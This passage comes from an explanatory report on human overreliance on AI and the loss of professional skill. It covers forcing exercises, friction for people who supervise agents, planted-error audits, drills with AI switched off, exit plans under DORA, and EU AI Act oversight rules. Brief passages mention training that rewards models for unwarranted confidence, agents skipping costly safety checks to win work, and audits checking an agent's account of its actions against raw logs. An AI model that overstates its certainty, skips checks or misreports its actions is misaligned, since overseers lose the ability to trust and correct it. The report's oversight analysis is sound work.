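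People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who considered changes accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no extra questions, which is the comparison a developer would care about most. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", though the evidence that it worked better than no exercise is weaker than the evidence that it worked better than the other exercise.

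The test may have understated the benefit. Before the exercises began, everyone answered a question about the plan and rated how ready the work was, so even the comparison group had some reason to think. Doing both exercises worked no better than examining assumptions alone.

Participants found the question about changes more helpful, although it had the worse result. A developer who chose between the two by asking users would probably have picked the wrong one. The assumptions exercise helped without increasing the mental effort people reported.

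### Explanations and stated uncertainty

Users can use an AI system's explanation to check its answer and reject a bad one, but checking takes effort, and people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased both trust and overreliance. They also report that people given explanations have generally performed better overall than people given only predictions, but have not been better at spotting wrong predictions.

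In their own experiment, explanations weren't enough to protect people, since participants still followed the AI's wrong choice 64% of the time when given one. The experiment can't show whether explanations do harm, because every version with AI included an explanation.

A partial explanation may work better than a full one because the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. In both tasks people could check the answers themselves, which is often not true of a medical recommendation.

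An AI system can state its uncertainty to help people focus on the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans, gets 20 wrong and marks 100 as uncertain. If 16 of the errors are among the marked scans, a radiologist can find most of the errors by rereading a tenth of the scans. If the marks are unrelated to the errors, the marked scans would contain only 2 errors on average. She may also look less carefully at the other 900, so poor uncertainty estimates could be worse than none.

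In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. Showing confidence might work better with language models, whose wording can sound confident whether or not they are right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models should express doubt in plain words or give a confidence score, and cite research in which signs of uncertainty affected how much people relied on AI. But they note that reliable estimates of uncertainty are still hard to compute for language models.

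Training can also discourage models from expressing uncertainty, because human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. Ibrahim and colleagues propose changing the rewards and the instructions to raters so that training no longer favours unwarranted certainty.

An AGI might estimate its own uncertainty much better than current models do. Most of its remaining errors could then be ones made with high confidence, and displaying its uncertainty would not warn people about those.

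### Friction for people who supervise agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to approve actions as well as answers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues suggest four ways for developers to make her stop and think:

- She records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. This also leaves a record that an auditor can examine later.
- She chooses whether and when to see the AI's output, so that she can still work unaided.
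- At important moments the system asks her a question, such as what evidence would change her mind.
- The agent can't take a consequential step until she has explicitly checked it. The system may also show her several options instead of one to accept or reject.

The meal experiment tested versions of the first two measures, and the assumptions exercise resembles the third. These studies give some reason to expect the measures to help, but the participants judged meals and writing plans rather than supervising an agent for eight hours.

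Friction can also fail if it comes too often. A 30-second delay on each of 200 scans would add 100 minutes to a radiologist's day, and she might spend the delays answering email instead of checking the scans. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) therefore propose varying friction by task, so that a system lets routine work through and asks for a justification when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

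Mitchell and colleagues make a similar proposal for approvals. The developer would specify what an agent may do without asking, let people review related actions together, and use software to check anything that needs no human judgement. In the earlier example, an agent makes 200 requests a day to schedule operating theatres. If 180 of them are easy to undo and the agent can proceed with those without asking, its overseer has 20 left to review, which takes an hour at three minutes each. The risk is then that the developer wrongly classes a harmful action as easy to undo, so nobody reviews it.

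Developers can also measure whether supervision is working. A system could record whether an overseer spends less time on each request while approving just as many, or whether she has stopped asking for more information. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output. If an overseer misses 8 of 20 planted errors in a month, her employer has evidence that she is missing many real ones too. The planted errors would need to be harmless if she approved them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the records to judge staff performance.

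In a chain of agents, the agents could do some of the checking themselves. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent will carry out any request that doesn't break a safety rule and pass the result on. They want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and either challenge them or ask a person. For example, an agent booking a kidney operation could stop if the referral was for the left kidney but the scan report was for the right. This might catch errors that no human would see in time, but it depends on agents noticing the problem, and agents that share a model may all miss it.

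### Hints instead of answers

Measures that make people check an AI's answer depend on the skill those people already have. In the meal experiment, people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time on the questions the AI got wrong, so they had some knowledge to use when made to check. If the AI had done the task for them for years, these measures might have had much less effect.

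Tutoring modes are designed to build that skill by giving hints, asking the learner to explain a step, or waiting for an attempt before helping. The best evidence for them is still the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which hints avoided most of the harm done by an open chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a finding by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that making beginner programmers set out their reasoning before they received AI-written code could keep them engaged and prevent passive copying.

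A tutoring mode slows learners down and protects them only while they use it. A student with homework due in an hour can open an ordinary chatbot instead. Tutoring is also a poor way to maintain trained professionals' skills, since an experienced radiologist with a full list of patients has little use for hints.

Explanations might help people learn as well as reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues cite research on contrastive explanations, which give the AI's reasons for choosing one option over a plausible alternative. In some cases these supported longer-term learning without making people less accurate at the task. A radiologist who first reads a scan and then learns why the system disagrees might benefit in the same way. But the experiments on forcing measured only the decisions people made with AI, not how well they did without it months later.

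### Giving some of the work back to people

The most direct way to preserve a skill is to let people use it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system that assigns tasks should "perhaps occasionally" give people work it would otherwise give to AI, purely to maintain their skills. When experts judge an AI's work, they could also write down their reasons or list what might go wrong.

For beginners, Tomašev and colleagues propose "curriculum-aware" routing. The system would track what each trainee can do and send her tasks slightly beyond that. At first an AI agent might do part of the task or provide a template, then withdraw this help as she improved. They expect trainees to learn more this way than by watching an agent. The approach would also restore some of the routine work through which beginners used to learn.

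They don't estimate how much extra time this would take, but an invented example shows one way to calculate it. Suppose each of the hospital's three radiologists signs off 200 AI readings a day, at two minutes each. The hospital then asks each radiologist to read ten of those scans without AI, at nine minutes each.

- **Time:** Each radiologist spends 7 extra minutes on ten scans, or 70 minutes a day. Over 250 working days, the three of them spend 875 extra hours, a little under half of a full-time job.
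- **Errors:** The radiologists read 7,500 scans a year unaided. Suppose 1 in 100 shows a tumour, so there are 75 tumours. If the system misses 2% and a radiologist alone misses 5%, the expected number of missed tumours rises from 1.5 to 3.75. About two more patients a year would have a tumour missed.

The hospital could avoid most of those errors by running the AI after the radiologist has recorded her reading. If their mistakes were independent and someone settled every disagreement correctly, together they would miss only 0.1% of tumours (0.05 × 0.02), fewer than the AI alone. In reality some scans are hard for both, and settling disagreements takes time. But when a decision can wait for a second reading, doctors can practise without putting patients at much risk. A surgeon can't practise this way, because her mistake may harm the patient before anyone can correct it.

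It is also unclear whether ten scans a day would be enough. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who always delegates 95% of her work ends up with a skill of about 0.03 if the decay rate is 2, and about 0.34 if it is 0.1. But the model counts only the share of work she does herself, and ten well-chosen scans a day may preserve more skill than that share suggests. Until someone measures how fast the skill decays, a hospital can't know whether an occasional task would preserve it or only slow its loss.

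If an AGI missed only 1 tumour in 1,000, having doctors practise without it would cause more additional errors than with today's AI, because doctors would fall further short of the system. A second reading by the AI would therefore be more valuable. Routing tasks to people would not help with tasks that no human could ever do.

### What would move the boundary between high and low skill

Huang and Vishnoi use their model to examine three other measures. A useful measure raises the boundary between the two outcomes, so people can delegate more at the start and still end up highly skilled.

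The first measure is for people to cut back their use of AI faster when their own work is better than the AI's. Huang and Vishnoi multiply the speed of that response by a number α (alpha) and find that α = 2 puts more starting points on the high-skill side of the boundary. But the rule does nothing while the AI is better than the person, so it follows from their equations that the boundary rises only for people who are already more skilled than the AI. The measure doesn't help the trainee with skill 0.4 who uses a system with skill 0.5.

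Another measure adds a cost, λ (lambda), to every delegated task. It could stand for self-control, a reward for practice or some friction in the software. The person then behaves as if the AI had a lower skill, θ̂, given by

(1 − θ̂)² = (1 − θₐ)² + λ

Suppose λ is 0.11. A system with skill 0.5 then has the same attraction as one with skill 0.4, since 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.6². With a decay rate of 2, the boundary at skill 0.4 rises from roughly 24% to about 43%. The trainee who delegated 30% of her scans was on course to lose her skill, but would now end up on the high-skill side.

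The remaining measure is a penalty when a teacher detects AI-written work. Let *q* be the chance of detection. A detected piece of work counts as having a loss of 1 − θₐ instead of the smaller (1 − θₐ)², so the expected loss from delegating is

(1 − *q*)(1 − θₐ)² + *q*(1 − θₐ)

For a system with skill 0.5, this is 0.25 + 0.25*q*. A teacher would have to detect 44% of AI-written work to have the same effect as a λ of 0.11. That is hard to do, and the model leaves out the harm of wrongly accusing students.

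The equations also imply that only the added cost would still work with a perfect AI. If θₐ = 1, a person's own work is never better, so the first measure never takes effect, and the penalty disappears because 1 − θₐ is zero. The cost λ doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes. With λ = 0.11, a perfect AI would attract people about as much as one with skill 0.67, and someone with skill above 0.67 would delegate less and less.

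This suggests that preserving skill alongside AGI would require people to value practice for itself, or an institution to reward it. That inference comes from a simple model, and Huang and Vishnoi haven't tested any of the three measures on people. The added cost would also make work worse in the short run, because people would do tasks that the AI does better.

### Developers' rules for their own models

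Some developers publish rules for how their models should treat a user's reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says its models should not foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, judged by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may only want working code, but someone who wants to become a programmer should get help with learning. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule to its Model Spec against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a different problem from losing a professional skill.

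The endorsement test respects people's choices and allows a model to teach those who want to learn. But it applies to one person at a time. A radiologist with forty scans waiting might reflect carefully and still want the system's reading. Her employer and every other hospital in the country might agree, and together they could end up with nobody able to take over from the system. A model also often can't tell whether the person asking is a trainee who needs the practice or an expert who doesn't.

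Models don't necessarily follow a published rule. Researchers could test whether they do by having simulated users reveal that they want to learn, and then counting how often the model helps these users do the work themselves. They would need to follow real users for much longer to find out whether the rule preserved anyone's skill.

### Whether users would accept being slowed down

The main obstacle to most of these measures is that users may prefer a system without them. A developer who adds friction loses revenue when customers leave, while the benefit may appear years later and go to someone else. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, a researcher says that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even if those systems improve their decisions. The researcher thinks professionals may be more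 willing to accept friction in medicine or law. Both claims are opinions rather than measurements of how many users leave.

The experiments partly support the worry that people will leave systems that make them think more. In the meal study, people rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences weren't statistically significant. Across versions, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. This fits the idea that people prefer systems that let them think less, but a rating after a few minutes can't show whether they would switch suppliers.

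Even a slight dislike could matter in a competitive market, where users can easily find a faster rival. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar pressure in markets where AI agents compete for work, because an agent that skips expensive safety checks can offer a lower price and a quicker result.

The obstacle is smaller where the user isn't the customer. A hospital that buys software for its radiologists can require them to record their own reading before they see the AI's, and can pay for the extra time. It has a reason to do so if missed tumours lead to lawsuits, but less reason to pay for practice that might be needed only if the AI failed in fifteen years, when its present managers will probably have left.

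For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues want governance rules to set "safety floors", meaning checks in areas such as payments and health data that nobody may skip to save time or money. If every supplier had to include the same check, none would lose customers by adding it. These floors cover checking AI's work but not the practice people need to judge it, so a supplier could meet them in full while its customers' skills continued to fade.

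## Which institutional measures could keep human competence?

Software can make a radiologist pause before she accepts an AI system's reading, but her hospital decides how many radiologists it employs, whether trainees get scans to read, and what happens if the supplier withdraws the system. Professions and governments set rules for those decisions. Most of the measures that could keep people competent have precedents in aviation, medicine or finance. Nobody has shown that any of them preserves skill through years of work with capable AI, so any claim that they would do so with AGI is an extrapolation.

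### Regular work without AI

To prevent deskilling, Mitchell and colleagues propose in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that employers have people regularly do their own tasks without AI, so that someone always understands the work well enough to oversee it. They also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to give them practice and a rest from supervising. The paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them.

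Aviation authorities have given similar advice for over a decade. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that flight data showed "an increase in manual handling errors", according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low. The European regulator, EASA (2013), issued a similar reminder but noted that its recommendations were not mandatory.

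The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to have pilots sometimes fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and perhaps an entire flight. The captain decides each time, based on the weather, the traffic, and the crew's experience and fatigue. The FAA advises against blanket rules. It also advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them, apparently because it didn't think anyone knew how much practice was enough.

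The FAA had also recently added six kinds of manual flying to the training that airlines must provide. These include flying with unreliable speed readings and recovering from a stall, the two problems that the crew of flight 447 failed to handle. The FAA encourages manual flying on ordinary flights but does not require it.

It's unclear how much difference the 2017 advice made. The FAA later drew up a survey of about 324 operators, asking how they had responded. Even complete answers would show only what the operators did, not whether their pilots flew better as a result.

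Practice is also easier to arrange at an airline than at a hospital. A plane has to land anyway, and the pilot can switch the autopilot back on if the approach goes badly. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided takes several minutes longer than one who signs an AI draft, and a manager with a waiting list will be tempted to cancel the unaided sessions. Voluntary guidance would probably fail in a busy hospital unless the rota set aside time for them. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to remove productivity targets that penalise careful work.

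A profession could instead test people. A medical board might require radiologists to read a set of old scans without AI every few years to keep their licences. This would reveal lost skill without endangering patients and give doctors a personal reason to practise. But people might practise only for the test, and the test would need to resemble the work they would face if the AI failed.

### Planted errors, breaks and separate roles

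Employers can also test their reviewers by planting errors, as airport security already does. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could add an old scan with a known tumour to a radiologist's list, with a false "no tumour" reading attached.

Measuring one person's performance takes many planted errors. In the earlier example, an overseer missed 8 of 20 in a month. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true miss rate between about 19% and 64%. If the hospital planted one error every working day and she missed 100 of 250 over a year, the range would narrow to about 34% to 46%. The extra checking would take her only minutes a day, but someone would have to create realistic errors and make sure none ended up in a patient's record.

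Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The right response depends on why the error was missed. A tired radiologist may need a rest, while one who can't recognise a tumour when rested needs training. Planted errors also test only whether a radiologist can check the AI's work. She might catch every one and still be too slow to read a full day's scans alone.

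Mitchell and colleagues propose several other changes to how employers organise supervision:

- Enforced breaks limit how long a person supervises without rest, and shifts divide long or risky tasks among several people.
- Employers assign oversight to people with enough expertise to judge the output.
- The person who approves an agent's work is not someone who benefits from its approval. For example, a manager with a monthly target for operations would not approve the AI's operating schedule.
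- Auditors re-examine past decisions and compare an agent's account of its actions with the raw logs.

Breaks, separate roles, planted errors and audits still work when the overseer's judgement has deteriorated. Training people to notice their own fatigue is less dependable, because it relies on the judgement of someone who is already tired. But none of these measures produces new experts.

### Training posts for beginners

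An employer can preserve a skill by hiring beginners and giving them work that AI could do. This helps new people learn the skill, which practice for existing staff can't do.

Medicine offers a precedent. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals part of the cost of training new doctors. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it justified the payments by arguing that training improves a hospital's care. The payments also reduce a hospital's loss when a doctor it trained leaves.

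The bank in the earlier example had 20 programmers, 12 fully trained and 8 still learning. If AI does the beginners' tasks, the bank gets little immediate value from those eight. Keeping their posts would cost £400,000 a year, using an invented figure of £50,000 each.

The bank might not need twelve people who can work unaided. If four were enough to keep payments running in an emergency, it could hire two beginners every three years instead of two every year. With the same turnover, it would eventually have about four trained programmers and fewer than three learners. The learners' posts would cost roughly £130,000 a year. This cheaper plan is riskier, though, because two resignations in one year could halve the trained group.

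A training post also has to include real practice. If the beginners spend five years approving the AI's code, the bank will have paid for training they didn't get. The experiments on learning suggest beginners should attempt tasks themselves before they see the AI's answer, but nobody has tested this over a whole apprenticeship.

### Drills with the AI switched off

Drills can test whether an institution is able to work without its AI systems. Many hospitals already rehearse working on paper in case their electronic records fail. They could do the same with AI by switching it off for a planned period and recording how much work people complete, how many mistakes they make and which tasks nobody knows how to do.

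Suppose the hospital with three radiologists, each able to read 50 scans a day, receives 600 scans a day, 200 of them urgent. A drill would show that the radiologists can read only 150, leaving 50 urgent scans unread. The hospital would need one more radiologist to cover the urgent scans, rather than the nine more it would need to read all 600. The other 400 scans a day would still wait, creating a backlog of 2,000 after a five-day week. The managers would then know roughly how long they could continue before the delays became dangerous.

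Drills can harm patients if the radiologists miss a real emergency. The hospital can reduce this danger by keeping the AI running where the radiologists can't see it, while another doctor watches its results for life-threatening findings they missed. Starting with a one-hour drill on a quiet day would also help. The main burdens on the hospital are overtime and postponed work.

A one-day drill every three months gives people four days of practice a year, which is probably too little to maintain a demanding skill. It is mainly useful for revealing problems that ordinary performance figures hide. A day without AI would have shown that the bank was losing its trained staff, even while its figures looked excellent.

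A hospital that uses a network of agents needs to run tests with individual agents switched off and with the whole network off. If it turns off only its booking agent, another agent may take over and the staff learn nothing about their own ability. But if it turns off everything, it may not discover which agent is hardest to replace.

### Exit plans and the Digital Operational Resilience Act

An exit plan sets out how an organisation would leave a supplier if the supplier failed, withdrew its product or raised its price. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, makes such plans compulsory for much of the sector. It covers the digital services these firms buy from outside companies. Its definition of a digital service is broad enough to include an AI model supplied by subscription, though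 it doesn't single out AI.

Suppose a bank buys an AI system that decides which payments to block as possible fraud. Under DORA, it would have to do roughly the following:

1. It decides whether the system supports a "critical or important" function, which fraud control very probably is.
2. Before signing the contract, it considers whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on that supplier for too much.
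3. It gets a contract with a transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves away.
4. It identifies alternatives and plans how to transfer the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house.
5. It writes down the exit plan, tests it and reviews it periodically. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or harming its service to customers.

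As a useful test, the bank could run last month's payments through a second supplier's system and compare its decisions with the current system's. The bank would also have to check that its staff could connect the new system to its payment software in time. If connecting it took six months and the transition period was three, the bank would learn before a crisis that its plan wouldn't work.

DORA requires firms to list their suppliers and prepare for a change, which addresses many of the problems the Pentagon had when it removed Claude. It offers less protection against a shutdown like that of Fable 5. A supplier ordered by a government to stop immediately can't honour a three-month transition period, so a bank also needs a substitute that is ready the same day. Keeping one ready means paying for two systems and repeating the tests whenever either changes.

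DORA also leaves a large gap, because it doesn't require a bank to keep anyone who can judge suspicious payments without AI. The bank can meet the duty to identify alternatives by naming another AI supplier, and "in-house" can mean a model running on its own computers. The law protects the continuity of a service but lets the firm decide how much of it people could provide.

### Decisions reserved for people

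Laws or employers' rules can reserve some decisions for people. This addresses the loss of authority that Kulveit and colleagues fear, and can preserve skill if people have to think the decisions through.

EU law has precedents for such measures. Data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU AI Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, except in some police, migration, border and asylum work.

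Reserving a decision for a person takes time and sometimes makes the decision less accurate. It also achieves little if the person can't make the decision herself. A doctor who must personally approve every treatment, but has ninety seconds and no independent opinion, will usually approve what the AI recommends. Legally the decision would be the doctor's, although the AI had in effect made it.

With AGI, the better reason to reserve decisions for people may be that they should have the authority, rather than that they decide better. A hospital board could reserve the power to change suppliers, switch the system off and set its goals. An AGI might advise the board well on all of these. But if the board let the system decide whether the hospital should keep using it, nobody could take the work back.

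### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, are especially relevant to overreliance. Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the knowledge and skill people need to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. Article 14 concerns human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of medical devices.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened Article 4. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The lawmakers argued that the stricter duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones in particular. The European Commission had wanted to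 remove companies' direct duty altogether, but the European Parliament rejected that in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The amendments left the text of Article 14 unchanged. It requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes as a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

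The amendments did delay Article 14. They came into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports, and the timetable is now as follows:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14, for listed uses such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
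| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The hospital's scan-reading system would probably fall under the 2028 date. The rules for high-risk systems will generally not cover systems already on the market before then, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some regulated products if other EU law protects people at least as well, and it has until August 2027 to specify which products.

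The AI Act's division of responsibility is poorly suited to reducing automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how long a radiologist has to review each scan. Even a radiologist who is aware of automation bias may sign drafts without checking them carefully.

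None of this amounts to a general duty to preserve human skill. Literacy under Article 4 means understanding AI, so a radiologist could complete a course on it and still lose the ability to read scans. The closest rule is in Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A court might decide that overseeing scan readings requires the ability to read scans, but even then a hospital could comply with one such person on duty. The article doesn't require the hospital to train a successor or keep enough people to take over the service, and the 2026 amendments didn't add such a duty.

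### Matching the measures to one system or many

A hospital that depends on a single supplier has different problems from one whose eight suppliers all use similar models, and some measures help with only one of them:

| Measure | If a supplier withdraws | If all the systems share a fault | If people have lost the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier and exit plan | Helps most | Helps little | Doesn't help |
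| Regular unaided practice | Helps if enough people take part | Helps people notice the fault and cover urgent work | Prevents much of the loss if there is enough practice |
| Planted errors | Don't help | Show whether reviewers would notice | Reveal weak checking but don't restore the skill |
| Training posts | Help after several years | Help after several years | Replace people who leave |
| Drills | Show how long people could manage | Show how long people could manage | Reveal the loss |

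Buying from a second supplier could reduce dependence on one dominant system, but if a single AGI were far better than its rivals, there might be no usable alternative. The hospital would then depend more on its own staff and on government control of the provider. Where rivals do exist, they may make the same mistakes. In the earlier calculation, having two systems lost most of its benefit when even a tenth of the failures had a common cause.

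With many agents, the measures an organisation can carry out also depend on who controls the agents, as Reid and colleagues point out. A hospital that runs all its own agents can stop them for a drill whenever it likes. In a marketplace shared with insurers and suppliers, it would need their agreement to stop the agents they own, though the marketplace's rules could require everyone to take part. On the open internet, nobody could order a full drill, so the hospital could only disconnect itself and see how well its staff coped.

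### Who pays for fallback capacity

A measure that would benefit everyone may not happen if one organisation has to pay for it. Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI system, and one considers keeping a team of radiologists in practice for £500,000 a year. If the system failed for a long time, the team could read urgent scans for all ten. If this protection is worth £100,000 a year to each hospital, it is worth £1 million in total, but a hospital that paid for the team alone would spend £500,000 for a benefit of £100,000. Each hospital would prefer another to keep the team, so nobody does. If all ten split the bill equally, each would pay £50,000 for protection worth £100,000.

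The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw a similar mismatch across AI risks in general. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable, but assigned the most responsibility to AI developers, governments and regulators. Those best able to reduce a risk may therefore have the least to lose from it, which Saeri and colleagues call a form of moral hazard.

**A mandate** makes every organisation pay to maintain human skills, so careful ones don't lose customers to careless rivals. Such a rule can keep an old skill alive, as it did with celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the stars. The US Naval Academy dropped the subject from its curriculum and brought it back in 2015 because enemies might interfere with satellite navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, because its students had to pass a licensing exam that covered it.

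Mandates have weaknesses too. Regulators may require the wrong amount of practice, which is presumably why the FAA warned against unsupported quotas. Organisations may do only enough to pass an inspection, and foreign rivals may not face the same rule. Lawmakers can also back down when companies complain about the cost, as they did with AI literacy.

**Procurement** lets a large buyer put these conditions into its contracts. A national health service could refuse to buy an AI system without a transition period, or buy services only from hospitals that hold drills. This needs no new law and can start with the next contract, but it applies only to organisations that want to sell to the buyer. The buyer must also accept higher prices and be willing to reject a popular product, which becomes harder once the buyer depends on it.

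**Insurers** could reward preparation by charging less to firms that can show they managed a day without AI. This works best when failures are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing £1 million. It can expect about ten claims a year and almost never more than 20, so premiums of a little over £10,000 per firm would cover them. If all the firms rely on one AGI and fail together, there are no claims in most years and £1 billion of claims in one year out of a hundred. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Insurers would probably exclude these simultaneous failures, which matter most here, from their policies.

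**Public provision** would make fallback capacity a shared service, like the emergency oil stocks some countries keep. A government could pay for training posts or for a reserve team of radiologists. The team would work in ordinary hospitals and read a fixed share of its scans without AI, because its members would lose their skill if they only waited for an emergency. Taxpayers could reasonably fund this, since everyone would benefit in a failure. The funding would be hard to maintain through many years without a failure, when a minister could cut it to save money without causing visible harm.

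For critical services, a mandate combined with public money for training looks strongest. The mandate stops rivals from undercutting a hospital that maintains its staff's skills, and public money helps pay for training that an employer would otherwise lose when trainees leave. Procurement rules can begin sooner. Insurance is better suited to the failure of one of many unrelated systems than to the failure of a single AGI.

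### Which skills are worth the expense

Badly chosen measures to keep people in practice harm people. The £500,000 for a reserve team could pay for more nurses or cancer screening, which might save more lives every year than the team would save in a rare failure. Letting people practise tasks that AI does better can also cause deaths directly, especially in surgery. Many old skills would be useless after a failure because the equipment and institutions that once supported them have gone, so an institution that tried to preserve every skill would waste most of its effort.

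One way to choose is to compare the cost of a skill with the disruption it would prevent. Let *p* be the chance each year of a long AI failure, *w* the number of weeks of disruption that the skill would save, and *h* the harm done in each of those weeks. Let *c* be the yearly cost of keeping the skill, including any harm done while people practise. The skill is worth keeping if

*p* × *w* × *h* > *c*

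Suppose a hospital without trained radiologists would need 104 weeks to restore urgent scan reading after a long AI failure, while one that kept a small team in practice would need 4. Keeping the team would then save 100 weeks. If each week without urgent scan reading does £1 million of harm and the team costs £500,000 a year, the team is worth keeping when the yearly chance of such a failure is above 0.5%, since 0.005 × 100 × £1 million = £500,000.

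These figures are invented, but the break-even chance is useful because managers don't know the real chance of a long failure. They can ask whether they have good reason to think one is rarer than once in 200 years. The system's record is too short to answer this, because it would take about 600 years without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance is below 0.5%. They would need other evidence, such as a tested substitute with a different design.

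The hospital has much less reason to preserve staff's skill at writing routine appointment letters. A clerk could relearn it in a day, and a late letter usually does little harm. If AI failed once every ten years, and keeping the skill saved one week of disruption at £10,000 a week, that would justify spending only £1,000 a year on it. The hospital should let AI write the letters and not try to maintain the skill.

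The formula leaves out two benefits of keeping a skill. People who have the skill may notice a fault that would otherwise continue for years, and a hospital that can leave a supplier can bargain over the price. These benefits matter most where results come late and there are few suppliers, so a skill that narrowly fails the test may still be worth keeping there.

Only some people need to keep a skill, too. The hospital needs enough of them to cover urgent work and to teach others if the failure lasts. For a less urgent skill, a few teachers nationwide might be enough. Written instructions alone are a weaker safeguard, because much of what a radiologist knows comes from practice with feedback. Where practice would endanger patients, people can use simulators or old cases. If those don't preserve the skill, it may be better to stop maintaining it.

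AGI would strengthen the case for keeping human skill in some ways and weaken it in others. A failure would do more harm, and recovery would be slower, because other hospitals would have no spare doctors to lend. But if the AGI were far better than any doctor, patients would also lose more when doctors treated them for practice. For treatments that only an AGI could devise, there would be no human skill to keep. A hospital could still make sure its doctors could give the best earlier treatment that people understood, and accept that patients would do worse until the system was working again.
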